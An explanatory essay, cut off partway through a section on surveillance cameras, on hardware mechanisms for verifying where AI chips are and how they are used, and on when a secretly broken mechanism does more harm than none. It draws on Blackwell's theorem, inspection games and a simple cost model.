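# When a secretly broken AI chip verification mechanism is worse than having none

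## What AI chip verification does and what it means for it to be secretly broken

AI chips are the specialised processors that companies use to train and run large AI systems. The American company Nvidia designs most of them. A verification mechanism is any technical feature, on the chip or attached to it, meant to show that someone is following a rule about AI chips. For example, it might be used to show that an exported chip is still in Malaysia, or that a data centre has stayed below an agreed amount of computation. These mechanisms range from software that an owner can install today to sealed enclosures that engineers have only begun to prototype. Governments want them mainly for export control. Researchers have also proposed them for treaties under which rival states would limit their AI development and check each other's compliance.

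Chips attract this attention because they are physical objects that a government can count and withhold, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that the supply chain depends on a few firms, and that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so rules aimed at them affect little else. Leading developers typically need more than 100,000 of these chips to train one frontier system. The computing power ("compute") behind leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years, according to Heim, Anderljung and colleagues in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*.

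The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that writes export controls, can decide who may buy a chip. It has no reliable way to know where the chip goes after the sale, as Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says in AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* Diversion means moving exported chips to a user or country that is not allowed to have them. In *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, says it is beyond dispute that diversion happens, but its volume is unknown.

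### From a key in the chip to a government's decision

Almost every proposal for closing that gap depends on attestation, in which a chip produces a cryptographically signed statement about its identity, software, location or use that a distant party can check. Nvidia already runs attestation as a commercial service for customers who want proof that a chip is genuine and its firmware (the lowest layer of its software) is unmodified before they trust it with sensitive data.

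At the factory, the manufacturer fuses a secret number, the private key, into the chip and puts a matching public key in a certificate that anyone may read. Only the holder of the private key can produce a valid signature, which anyone can check with the public key. When the chip starts up, built-in hardware confirms that the firmware carries the manufacturer's signature, and the chip records a short mathematical fingerprint of each piece of code and each important setting. Later, a remote checker sends the chip a new random number. The chip puts that number and the fingerprints into a report, signs it with the private key and sends it back. Because the number is new each time, nobody can pass off an old report as a current one.

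The checker must then decide whether the fingerprints are the right ones. Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* describes a verification service that fetches the "golden" measurements the company publishes for authentic components, compares them with the chip's report and returns a signed result. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the terms that the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, uses for these roles. The chip is the attester, the service that appraises its evidence is the verifier, and whoever acts on the result is the relying party. In export control or arms control, the relying party is a government, which may act on the result by approving a sale, skipping an inspection or holding back its own AI programme.

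A valid signature proves only that whoever made it had the key. Concluding that a particular chip is in a particular condition also requires assuming that the key never left the chip and that the measuring code measures the chip accurately. The report also covers only part of the chip's state. Recording all of it would be impractical for a modern AI chip, so Nvidia's engineers measure the parts that matter most for security.

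Chip security has traditionally protected users from outsiders. O'Gara and colleagues observe that when a government uses the same features to monitor a chip's owner, the user becomes the potential attacker, with physical access to the device and as much time as the attack requires. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that commercial systems of this kind generally don't promise to resist sophisticated physical attacks. A cloud customer can probably accept this, since a cloud company that attacked its own machines would be risking its business. A government checking on a rival state is in a much worse position because the rival controls the building where the chips are kept. Researchers have repeatedly defeated commercial attestation systems.

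### What governments would use it for

The use closest to practice is ping-based location verification. A trusted "landmark" server in a known place sends a challenge to a chip, the chip signs a reply, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so a round trip of *t* seconds puts the chip within a distance of *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, or about 1,000 if the signal went through optical fibre, where light is slower. With several landmarks, the chip must lie where their circles overlap. Network congestion makes the circles larger. Officials therefore learn where the chip cannot be, but not what it is computing. They "can rule out that the chip is further away" than its intended buyer, as the researcher Erich Grunewald puts it in Transformer's *Chip location verification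 is the new export control battleground*. If the delay is too long to exclude a forbidden country, O'Gara and colleagues suggest, regulators could assume the chip is there.

Usage reporting addresses that question with a meter on the chip. The meter counts some proxy for work done, such as clock cycles, arithmetic operations or data moved to memory, and the chip signs the count. By adding up the counts across a data centre, a regulator could judge whether a training run had crossed a legal threshold. Licensing uses the meter to enforce a limit. The chip does as much work as a signed licence permits, then stops or slows drastically until its owner obtains another. One design that Ansari describes drops an unlicensed chip to 1% of its performance. Intel already sells something similar, Intel On Demand, under which customers pay to unlock functions of a processor they own. A clean report is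 a result from the mechanism showing no violation. Under licensing, it would be the regulator's own record that no licence was issued, which presumably means that no work was done.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are the most ambitious design. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding them to AI chips as a basis for international governance. A separate "guarantee processor" monitors what the AI chip does and checks it against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure protects the hardware from tampering. The guarantee processor would be open source, so that states that distrust each other could each check that it has no backdoor, and its rules could change only with the approval of parties named in advance. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) distinguishes two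 kinds of enclosure. A tamper-evident enclosure shows traces of interference, which is enough for checking claims about past use, provided someone inspects it. For promises about future use, the paper calls for a tamper-responsive enclosure, which permanently disables the chip before an intruder can bypass the rules.

### Heim's warning, and what engineers have built since

Lennart Heim, lead author of the work on computing power cited above, warned in 2024 that premature advocacy of chip mechanisms could have unintended consequences. The mechanisms were mostly still proposals then, and flexHEG was proposed only that August. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, had made the case for location checks the same year in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, judging schemes based on signal delay the most promising.

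Ansari warns that advocacy could backfire by producing policies that ignore determined opponents, which may create a "false sense of security" and delay the development of anything sturdier. A more immediate danger is that a government gives something up because it believes the clean reports, for example by relaxing an export control, cutting an inspection budget or agreeing to a pause. A reliance effect is a precaution that a government drops, or a concession it makes, because it trusts the mechanism. The reliance harm is the loss that follows if the mechanism is secretly broken.

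How pressing this is depends on what exists, and by late 2026 the answer differs a great deal from one mechanism to the next.

Location checks are the most developed form of AI chip verification. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated delay-based verification on Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip. Nvidia has also built its own location software, which uses the chips' security features, according to a December 2025 Reuters report relayed in The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. Installation is optional, and the software comes first to the newer Blackwell generation (Outlook Business, *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*). No US law yet requires location checks. The Chip Security Act would, but in mid-November it was still a candidate for inclusion in the annual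 defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Assessments of location checks have become slightly less favorable as the technology has come closer to use. Ansari cites an earlier estimate that a network of several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. CSET calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial", says the method's significant shortcomings have received too little attention, and recommends a testing period before any mandate. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by physical quirks of its hardware, so the check no longer depends on a stored key. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

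Attestation is an ordinary commercial product, as the Nvidia service shows. But according to Ansari, attestation that would withstand a state that physically possesses the chips still needs research and development.

Metering and licensing belong in that class too. The H100 has counters that track much of what a regulator would want, but its designers meant them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against anyone trying to cheat. According to an estimate Ansari quotes, leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop a purpose-built version, which would then take about four more years to spread widely. In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, Representative Bill Foster describes plans for a bill that would direct regulators to stop unlicensed chips from starting up.

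FlexHEGs are further from deployment. FlexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024 and showed an early prototype that month, according to *Can hardware save us from software*, but the design was not ready to deploy. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027. They also estimate that a version built into the chip would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older hardware at the frontier after a manufacturer begins serious work. A manufacturer that began in December 2026 would reach that point between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. Parts that technicians could fit to existing chips would be quicker to deploy but probably easier for an attacker to detach.

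Governments are closest to relying on software location checking, which is one of the easier verification mechanisms to attack. The designs that might justify a treaty are not yet usable.

### Four states of a mechanism

Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, which is a quality of a system, from trust, which is a choice somebody makes about it. Either can exist without the other, so calling a verification mechanism "broken" is ambiguous unless one says what has happened to each.

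| State | Can a party with reason to cheat defeat it? | Does the relying party believe it works? |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | There is nothing to defeat | There is nothing to believe in |
| Working | No | Yes |
| Openly broken | Yes | No |
| Secretly broken | Yes | Yes |

To defeat a mechanism is to be able to break the rule and still produce a clean report. A rival that has a reliable method and is saving it for later has already defeated the mechanism, even though the harm comes only with use. (The table omits a sound mechanism that the government distrusts. Such a government keeps all its other precautions, so no reliance effect arises.)

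An openly broken mechanism is mostly a waste of money. The government that would have relied on it knows that the reports are worthless and behaves much as it would without them. A secretly broken mechanism looks to the government exactly like a working one, because the same clean reports arrive on the same schedule with the same valid signatures. The government can tell which one it has only from evidence outside the mechanism, such as an inspector's findings, a defector's account, or a shipment found in the wrong port.

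A mechanism can also be secretly broken against one attacker and still work against others. Ansari sorts attackers into commercial firms, well-resourced groups outside government, and states with specialised laboratories. A location check might stop a smuggling ring but fail against an intelligence service. It would still count as secretly broken, because one party with reason to cheat had defeated it.

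#### Neighbouring failures

Some mechanisms are known to be weak. In *The Chip Security Act*, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports location checks, concedes that purely software-based methods resist spoofing less well than tamper-proof hardware would. It defends them as a cheap deterrent, especially against large projects that would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. A government that accepts this description can treat a clean report as weak evidence and keep its inspectors. The danger is that officials still trust the check too much, for instance if they believe that only a state laboratory could beat it when an ordinary smuggler can. A mechanism is secretly broken if somebody has defeated it and officials still believe it works well enough for the decision at hand, even if they know that such mechanisms have weaknesses in general.

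A false alarm is the opposite error, a report of a violation that did not happen. O'Gara and colleagues worry about false alarms from tamper-responsive enclosures, because a rate that is tiny for one chip adds up across a cluster. If one chip in 10,000 raised a false alarm each year, a site with 100,000 chips would have ten a year. False alarms interrupt legitimate work and take up investigators' time, but they do not produce reliance harm, because their direct effect is to make a government more careful.

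Gaps in coverage are easier to confuse with secret breaks, because the damage can look the same. Manufacturers are still making chips with no verification feature, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that every year of delay adds to their number. Where the feature is optional, an owner can also decline to install it. Covert compute, meaning AI chips that a party to an agreement hides or uses in breach of it, could consist entirely of such hardware, even if every report from a chip with the feature were true. The mistake would be to conclude from those reports that all chips are where they should be, when the reports cover only some of them. A government can at least estimate the size of this gap by comparing production and sales records with the list of chips that report. That comparison would not reveal a secret break, because the chip is on the list and its report is false.

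#### Two hard cases

A mechanism with a fatal flaw that nobody has found is still working under the definition above, because no party can yet cheat and still get a clean report, so every clean report so far can be trusted. Calling it secretly broken would make the term useless, since almost any complicated chip probably has some undiscovered flaw. The flaw does raise the chance that the mechanism becomes secretly broken later, which depends on who finds it first. Secrecy about the design may do harm here. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes how the lack of public specifications and the proprietary nature of Nvidia's system make it hard for outside researchers to analyse the security features on which attestation depends. With fewer independent researchers looking, a well-funded state probably has a better chance of finding the flaw first. If it does, the mechanism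 becomes secretly broken at once, with no change in its reports.

Suppose an export agency learns from an intelligence source that a rival can fake location reports, and it classifies the finding to protect the source. The legislature, unaware of the flaw and still impressed by years of clean reports, passes a law permitting sales to any buyer whose chips report their location. Because parts of the same government can know different things, "the relying party" should mean whoever makes a particular decision, and a mechanism should be called secretly or openly broken relative to that decision. The mechanism is openly broken for the agency, which sets its own inspection schedule and can send people to look, but secretly broken for the legislators voting on the law. The agency's knowledge can prevent the harm only if it reaches the legislators before the vote or the agency has the power to refuse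 the sales afterwards.

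## The conditions under which trusted but false information does more harm than no information

The legislators in that example relied on false location reports when they voted, and would have done better with no reports. This is a little surprising, because a well-known theorem in statistics implies that free information cannot hurt the person who receives it. But the theorem holds only under certain conditions, and a government that relies on AI chips to report on a rival may not meet them.

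### Blackwell's theorem

The American statistician David Blackwell compared sources of evidence, which he called experiments, without assuming what decision they would inform. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) uses an earlier definition, under which one experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, someone who sees the first can do at least as well as someone who sees the second. Blackwell proved that this holds whenever adding random noise to the first experiment's results could reproduce the second's. He also proved the converse for problems with two possible states of the world, such as "cheating" and "not cheating", and generalised the result in 1953. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* states the result in modern terms: every Bayesian decision-maker (one who revises beliefs by the rules of probability) can expect to do at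 least as well with the more informative signal.

Having no information is equivalent to having a signal so noisy that it is worthless. A free signal never lowers a Bayesian's expected payoff, because she can always ignore it. Suppose an official would keep an export rule in place if she had no reports. When a clean report arrives, she works out the new chance that the buyer is cheating, and relaxes the rule only if relaxing it has the higher expected payoff at that chance. Otherwise she keeps it. She will sometimes be wrong, but on average she gains when a report changes her decision.

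Poor quality alone can't make a mechanism worse than none. A location check that misses half of all smugglers is still worth having if it is free and the official using it knows that it misses half. If she knows that every smuggler can beat it, she ignores it and loses nothing.

The argument holds only if the official knows how reliable the signal is and is free to ignore it, and if the buyer behaves the same way whether or not the official receives it. All three conditions can fail when the signal comes from a rival's chips.

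### When the government misjudges reliability

Suppose an export agency supervises 1,000 buyers and expects 200 of them to divert their chips. It believes its mechanism detects 90% of cheats. For simplicity, assume the mechanism never accuses an honest buyer. The agency would then expect 820 clean reports, 800 from honest buyers and 20 from undetected cheats, and would estimate the chance that a buyer with a clean report is cheating at 20/820, or 2.4%.

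Now suppose half of the cheats can defeat the mechanism. Those 100 all get clean reports, and so do 10 of the other 100, because the mechanism catches only 90% of cheats even when it works.

| What is true | Cheats with clean reports | All clean reports | Chance that a buyer with a clean report is cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism works as believed | 20 | 820 | 2.4% |
| Half of cheats can defeat it | 110 | 910 | 12.1% |
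| All cheats can defeat it | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |

If *c* is the prior chance of cheating and *m* is the chance that a cheat gets a clean report, the chance of cheating after a clean report is *cm*/(*cm* + 1 − *c*). When every cheat can defeat the mechanism, *m* is 1 and the result equals *c*. A clean report then provides no information, but the agency still believes the chance of cheating is 2.4%.

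In the second case the agency gets only 90 alarms instead of the 180 it expected, but a working mechanism would also produce 90 alarms if only 100 buyers were cheating. An agency that trusts the mechanism will probably conclude that cheating is rarer than it feared, and lower its estimate of the chance that a buyer with a clean report is cheating to 10/910, or 1.1%. The true chance is 12.1%, so the agency becomes more confident in clean reports as its estimate moves further from the truth.

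#### Which chance of a break matters

In the second case, 100 of the 1,000 buyers can defeat the mechanism. The formula should use the chance that a buyer can defeat it *given that the buyer is cheating*, which is 50%. Using the 10% rate for all buyers instead gives a result of 4.5%, which is far too low. Honest buyers have no reason to look for a way around the mechanism, so their failure to find one is no evidence about whether cheating buyers can.

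The two figures can differ widely because the ability to defeat the mechanism and the intention to divert chips go together. A buyer who plans to divert chips will pay for an attack, and a buyer who comes across an attack may be tempted to start diverting. A test programme that sampled ordinary chips in ordinary data centres could find almost no tampering even if most serious cheats were defeating the mechanism.

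The economics paper *Confidence and Organizations* (2026) models misplaced confidence in a signal that reveals the truth with probability *ρ* and is otherwise random noise. The recipient acts as if the probability were *ρ* + *κ*, so a positive *κ* means too much trust in the signal. A defeated chip is worse than this model suggests, because its forged reports always favour the cheat, whereas random noise would sometimes make the cheat look guilty.

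#### When overconfidence changes a decision

A false belief does harm only when it changes what someone does. Suppose the agency gains 1 unit of benefit by relaxing the rules for an honest buyer and loses 8 by relaxing them for a cheat. If *p* is the chance that the buyer is cheating, the expected benefit of relaxing them is (1 − *p*) − 8*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below 1/9, or about 11%.

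With no mechanism, *p* is 20% and the agency rightly keeps its rules. With a mechanism that it believes to be 90% effective, it estimates *p* at 2.4% and relaxes them. If half the cheats can defeat the mechanism, *p* is really 12.1%, and an agency that knew this would keep its rules. By relaxing them for the 910 buyers with clean reports, the agency gains 800 and loses 880, a net loss of 80. The mechanism also catches 90 cheats, so the agency still does better than it would with no mechanism if each catch is worth more than about 0.9. If every cheat can defeat the mechanism, the net loss is 800 and the mechanism catches no one.

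Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, gives an example with the same structure. An action yields 20 in a good state and loses 30 in a bad one, so it is worth taking only if the chance of the good state is above 60%. That chance starts at 50%, and a favourable signal should raise it to 56.25%. A decision-maker who overreacts to the signal believes it is 62.5% and takes the action, at an expected loss of 1.875. Without the signal, she would not have acted, and her payoff would have been zero.

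Whitmeyer notes that for anyone who overreacts to signals, there is always some decision in which information does unboundedly more harm than having none. Someone who underreacts, ending up with a belief between her old one and the correct new one, can miss opportunities but never does worse than with no information, a result Whitmeyer credits to earlier work by Morris and Shin and by Braghieri. For the agency, any estimate between 12.1% and 20% would have been safe. This is a good reason to discount clean reports heavily when nobody is sure how many cheats can forge them.

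Whitmeyer also considers judging the decision-maker's choices by her own beliefs. By that standard, information always looks at least as good as none, because she changes course only when she expects to gain. An agency that evaluates its mechanism using its own estimate of reliability will therefore conclude that the mechanism helps, even if it doesn't.

### When the opponent adapts

So far the number of cheats has stayed fixed at 200. Blackwell's theorem makes a similar assumption, since it concerns a player facing nature, which doesn't respond to what the player knows. When the player faces a rival who does respond, even true information can be harmful.

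*Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) uses an example from economics in which two firms make the same product. Suppose the price is 12 minus the total quantity made, and production is free. If the firms choose at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. Now let the second firm see the first firm's output before choosing its own. The first firm makes 6 units, knowing that the second firm's best reply is to cut its output to 3, and the second firm's profit falls to 9. The second firm's information was accurate. It lost because the first firm knew it would act on the information, and it could not credibly promise to ignore it.

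#### Wittman's paradox

Arms control specialists met the same problem during the Cold War. *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* (Wittman, 1989) analyses how countries behave under an agreement they can verify only imperfectly. It gives a framework for deciding whether such an agreement is desirable and identifies what sustains it without an outside enforcer. It also derives how better verification technology changes the likelihood of cheating and the use of the technology. Several of these results are what Wittman calls paradoxes of information, including that the parties will use the technology less often as it improves.

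The simple inspection game helps show how that could happen. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes a version in which a cheat gains *g* but incurs a larger penalty *p* if inspected. Inspecting costs money, which is wasted if inspections are so frequent that nobody cheats, but if they are too rare, everybody cheats. The only stable outcome is for inspections to be just frequent enough that cheating and honesty have the same expected payoff, which happens when the inspection rate is *g*/*p*.

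That version assumes that an inspection always catches a cheat. If it does so with probability *q*, the required inspection rate becomes *g*/(*pq*), so better technology means fewer inspections. With *g* = 1 and *p* = 4, an inspector must inspect 50% of the time if the technology works half the time, and 25% of the time if it always works.

Suppose the inspector buys the new technology and cuts inspections to 25%, but the rival has secretly defeated the improvement, so *q* is still one half. The expected penalty for cheating is now 0.25 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.5 and the gain is 1, so a rival that was previously indifferent now cheats every time. All the harm comes from the cut in inspections, since the new technology is no worse at detection than the old. Even a rather small hidden shortfall in *q* is enough to cause this, because a cost-conscious inspector does only as many inspections as seem necessary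 to deter cheating.

Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, found a similar sudden jump in losses in a model of a nuclear test treaty. One country, Blue, sets the threshold its instrument readings must reach before it accuses the other, Red, of a violation. Blue does best by being as lenient as it can while still deterring Red, so the best threshold is right at the edge of the range where deterrence works. Small errors in setting it can then cause very large losses. Weissenberger thought that some extra deterrence beyond the apparent optimum was a natural precaution.

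#### What a better test does to cheating

Improvements in verification are not generally self-defeating. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, criticises "myopic thinking", which ignores how the other side will respond to a change in one's own system. In his model, a country decides whether to cheat, knowing how good the test is, and an observer reads the imperfect test and decides whether to accuse the country. In one example, a better test cuts the chance of cheating from 53% to 12%. After an "innocent" result, the chance that the country has cheated is 3.4% with the better test, compared with 50% with the old one.

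In another example, a better test raises the chance of cheating from 12.5% to 14.3%. The observer uses the better test to accuse more cautiously, and its rate of false accusations falls from 24% to 10%. The inspected country expects this caution and cheats more often. The observer is still better off because it values the reduction in false accusations.

O'Neill assumes that both sides know how good the test is, and his first example shows the harm that can follow when the observer is wrong about this. The observer's payoff is 1 if the other country complies and is not accused, 0 if the observer makes an accusation and the agreement breaks down, and −1 if cheating goes unpunished. With the better test, the observer never accuses after an "innocent" reading. Suppose the inspected country secretly learns to produce that reading at will. It will then always cheat, because every country in the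 model gains from unpunished cheating. The observer believes the chance of cheating is 3.4% when it is 100%, and gets −1 every time. With no test, it could have guaranteed a payoff of 0 by walking away from the agreement.

### When an institution has to act on the report

An official who privately doubts a clean report can still do harm if the law obliges her to act on it. A statute might require the agency to approve sales to any buyer whose chips report an allowed location. The official could then no longer ignore the report, an option on which Blackwell's theorem depends. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020) contains a game in which a player would rather not receive some information, or would like to commit to ignoring it, whereas the statute commits the official to acting on it.

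Binding rules do help in arms control, because a threat to respond to violations won't deter a rival who expects the government to back down. Weissenberger's Blue has to commit to acting on the detector. Otherwise, once Red is complying, Blue would be tempted to accept everything to avoid false accusations. O'Neill doubts that governments can bind themselves this way, and thinks it safer not to assume they can unless someone can identify a political mechanism that forces them to follow through. Legislation is probably the best candidate, though legislatures can change their minds.

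A commitment to accuse also does harm when Red would have complied anyway, because every false alarm then leads to a pointless confrontation. Weissenberger derives conditions under which Blue should not verify at all, and finds that Blue should put less emphasis on verification the more likely it is that Red would comply anyway. So even a mechanism that nobody has broken can be worse than none if the government must act on its false alarms.

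A law can deter cheating by requiring a response to an alarm, without also requiring a concession, such as an export licence, after a clean report. Requiring the concession adds little deterrence and creates reliance on the reports, so a forged one leads directly to a licence.

### The two thresholds

A small model shows how bad the odds have to be. It needs four quantities:

- *D* is the benefit of a working mechanism that requires no relaxation, such as catching smugglers whom inspectors would have missed.
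- *R* is the extra benefit that the government gets by relaxing, for example from additional exports or a smaller inspection budget.
- *H* is the reliance harm.
- *b* is the chance that the mechanism is secretly broken.

Having no mechanism is worth 0. If the government installs the mechanism but keeps all its other precautions, it gets *D* when the mechanism works and nothing when it doesn't:

Value without relaxing = (1 − *b*)*D*

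If it trusts the mechanism and relaxes, it gets both benefits when the mechanism works and suffers the harm when it doesn't:

Value with relaxing = (1 − *b*)(*D* + *R*) − *bH*

Relaxing is the better choice when the second value is larger than the first. The *D* terms cancel, leaving (1 − *b*)*R* > *bH*, which rearranges to

*b* < *R*/(*R* + *H*).

This is the relaxation threshold. *D* doesn't affect it, because the government gets *D* whether or not it gives up another precaution. A mechanism's ability to catch smugglers, however good, is therefore no reason to give one up.

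The whole arrangement is worse than having no mechanism when the value with relaxing falls below 0. That happens when *bH* > (1 − *b*)(*D* + *R*), or

*b* > (*D* + *R*)/(*D* + *R* + *H*).

This is the break-even probability. It is never lower than the relaxation threshold, because here *D* does help to pay for the harm.

Take *D* = 1, *R* = 1 and *H* = 8, so that the harm from misplaced reliance is eight times the gain from relaxing. The relaxation threshold is 1/9, or 11%, and the break-even probability is 2/10, or 20%. (It is a coincidence that the prior chance of cheating in the earlier example was also 20%.)

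| Chance of a secret break | Install and relax | Install, keep precautions | No mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.50 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 15% | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 30% | −1.00 | 0.70 | 0 |

Between 11% and 20%, installing the mechanism and relaxing other precautions is better for the government than having no mechanism, but worse than installing it and keeping the precautions. At 15%, relaxing them leaves the government 0.35 worse off. An evaluation that only compares the programme with having no mechanism would show a success and miss this loss.

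If the government relaxes its precautions, it is better off without the mechanism when *b*, the chance of a break, is above 20%. Installing the mechanism and keeping the precautions is still worth 0.70 when *b* is 30%, so a government that knew *b* and was free to choose would never end up below zero. It can end up there only if it believes *b* is under 11% when it is really over 20%, or if it has to relax the precautions whatever it believes. A law that forces it to relax them removes the option in the middle column of the table. The break-even probability is the right test for whether to have the mechanism only under such a law.

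These are averages, calculated before anybody knows whether the mechanism is broken. If it is secretly broken and the government has relaxed, the result in the model is −*H*, which is worse than having no mechanism whenever *H* is positive. A government can use the thresholds to decide whether to rely on a mechanism that might be broken.

If people don't relax, the mechanism's value is (1 − *b*)*D*, which cannot be negative, even if *b* is 100%. So, apart from running costs, a secretly broken mechanism is worse than none only through what people stop doing or concede because they trust it.

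### How well the premises hold

That conclusion holds only if "running costs" include, besides electricity and salaries, the confrontations that false alarms cause and any secrets that the mechanism gives away. An article in War on the Rocks argues that every additional measure of assurance in AI arms control may expose strategically valuable information, and that limiting the exposure leaves more uncertainty about compliance. If a rival learned about a country's AI programme through the verification system, this would harm the country even if it had relaxed nothing. These harms reduce the value of installing the mechanism but do not change the relaxation threshold.

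The model undervalues a broken mechanism by treating it as worthless, since it may still deter cheats who believe it works. Counting that benefit raises the break-even probability. It doesn't change the relaxation threshold, because the deterrent effect is the same whether or not the government relaxes.

Setting "no mechanism" at zero hides an assumption about what would otherwise have happened. If a government was going to approve the exports anyway, under commercial or diplomatic pressure, then the mechanism did not cause the relaxation. *R* and *H* both drop out, and even a badly broken mechanism does no reliance harm. Ignorance can also help or harm in its own right. Benson and Wen (2012), in *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*, compare nuclear arming with and without verification. They find that "deterrence by doubt", where rivals hold back because they don't know what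 a state has, can be Pareto optimal (no alternative would help one side without hurting the other) under limited conditions, but that in other circumstances the ambiguity leads to arming and conflict. *D* should therefore be larger where not knowing is dangerous.

The model also depends on trust leading to real-world concessions, for which there is at least a Cold War precedent. Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* says that confidence in satellites and other remote monitoring led the United States, by the late 1960s, to discuss arms control provisions that would have been unthinkable a decade earlier. The foundation, a conservative think tank, presents this as a relaxation of standards, but one could equally call it the purpose of verification. On either reading, officials offered more because they believed they could see more, which is all the model requires on this point.

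A government can also drop only some of its precautions. If harm grows in proportion to the share dropped, partial relaxation is never better than both extremes. But harm may grow faster, for instance if a rival can do little with a few diverted chips but a great deal with a large cluster. Suppose *H* is multiplied by the square of the share of precautions dropped, and *b* is 15%. With the earlier numbers, dropping about 35% of precautions is best, with a total value of 1.00, compared with 0.85 for dropping none and 0.50 for dropping all. A government unsure of its mechanism could therefore reasonably relax a little, provided it can avoid relaxing further.

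The weakest premise is probably that *b* stays the same whatever the government does. Relaxing increases what a rival can gain from a secret break, so the rival has reason to spend more on finding one. Suppose *b* is 5% while the government keeps its precautions and 15% once it drops them. An analyst who measures 5% beforehand will compare 1.50 with 0.95 and recommend relaxing, but the government will then get only 0.50. The right comparison uses a different *b* for each policy, and testing the mechanism before the policy changes can only estimate the *b* that applies while the precautions are in place.

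How strongly cheats adapt will vary. A state with its own chip laboratories can assign more engineers when the prize is larger. A smuggler may find it cheaper to buy older chips that have no verification feature, in which case *b* hardly changes and the harm comes from the chips the mechanism doesn't cover. A cheat who thinks he has found a way to defeat the mechanism may not be able to test it safely, because a failed attempt could set off the alarm.

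## What a broken mechanism still prevents, and for how long

Doubts like these are useful to the government. A would-be smuggler who believes a location check works may decide not to smuggle chips, even if somebody has found a way to fool it. Residual deterrence is the cheating that a broken mechanism still prevents because some would-be cheats believe it works. Its size depends mainly on who knows about the break, which also affects how soon the government is likely to find out.

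### Who knows about the break

In the earlier example, an export agency has 1,000 buyers, 200 of whom would divert chips if they expected to get away with it. Suppose 190 of the 200 are ordinary smugglers who would each divert 100 chips a year, and 10 are front companies for a rival state that would each divert 5,000. With no mechanism, the 200 would divert a total of 69,000 chips a year. Assume that those who know how to defeat the mechanism divert chips, and that the rest hold back as long as the agency appears to trust the mechanism.

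| Who knows how to defeat it | Would-be cheats who hold back | Cheats the agency falsely trusts | Chips diverted a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| The rival state | 190 | 10 | 50,000 |
| The rival state and half the smugglers | 95 | 105 | 59,500 |
| Everyone except the agency | 0 | 200 | 69,000 |
| Everyone, including the agency | 0 | 0 | Up to 69,000 |

If nobody has found the flaw, the mechanism still works in practice and every clean report is true.

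If only the rival state has found the flaw, the smugglers hold back because they correctly expect the mechanism to catch them. The agency has then stopped 95% of the would-be cheats, and 99% of its clean reports are true. But it has prevented only 28% of the diversion, because the rival wants most of the chips.

The method may then reach many of the smugglers, perhaps because someone sells it. The others hold back only because they don't know how to cheat safely. If everyone but the agency knows the method, the mechanism prevents nothing and the agency trusts all 200 cheats.

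Once the agency learns that the mechanism is broken, it stops trusting the reports, and the amount of diversion depends on its other precautions. If it learns of the break before the smugglers do, it has a reason to keep quiet, because they will hold back for as long as they believe the mechanism works. But keeping quiet could also leave legislators believing that it works.

In any one year, a break that only the rival knows about does less damage than a widely known one. But over time it is probably the worst of all, because it is likely to last longest. At 50,000 chips a year, it does more total damage than a break known to everyone but the agency if it stays hidden 38% longer, and it could stay hidden much longer than that. If inspectors visit 20 buyers at random and can recognise diversion when they see it, they have about an 18% chance of finding at least one cheat when only the rival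 knows about the break, and a 99% chance when everyone but the agency does.

A break that only the rival can use is also the one most likely to persuade a government to give up other precautions, because ordinary smuggling really has fallen and an honest inquiry would confirm it. The rival has good reason to keep the method from smugglers, who could carelessly reveal it. All this assumes that the rival is the main danger. If most of the harm came from many small buyers, a break that spread among smugglers would be worse.

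### Cameras that hardly anyone watches

Chip tracking is too new to show how well a defeated mechanism deters people. The best available evidence comes from other kinds of monitoring.

Gómez, Mejía and Tobón (2020), in *The Deterrent Effect of Surveillance Cameras on Crime*, studied a programme in Medellín, Colombia, that added many cameras but no extra operators to watch them. The city chose 587 sites in 2013 and had installed 448 cameras by April 2015. The order of installation depended on permits and logistics, so they could compare places that already had a camera with similar places still waiting for one. Twelve operators worked each shift, and the number of cameras per operator rose from 32 to 69, so there was little chance that anyone was watching when a crime took place.

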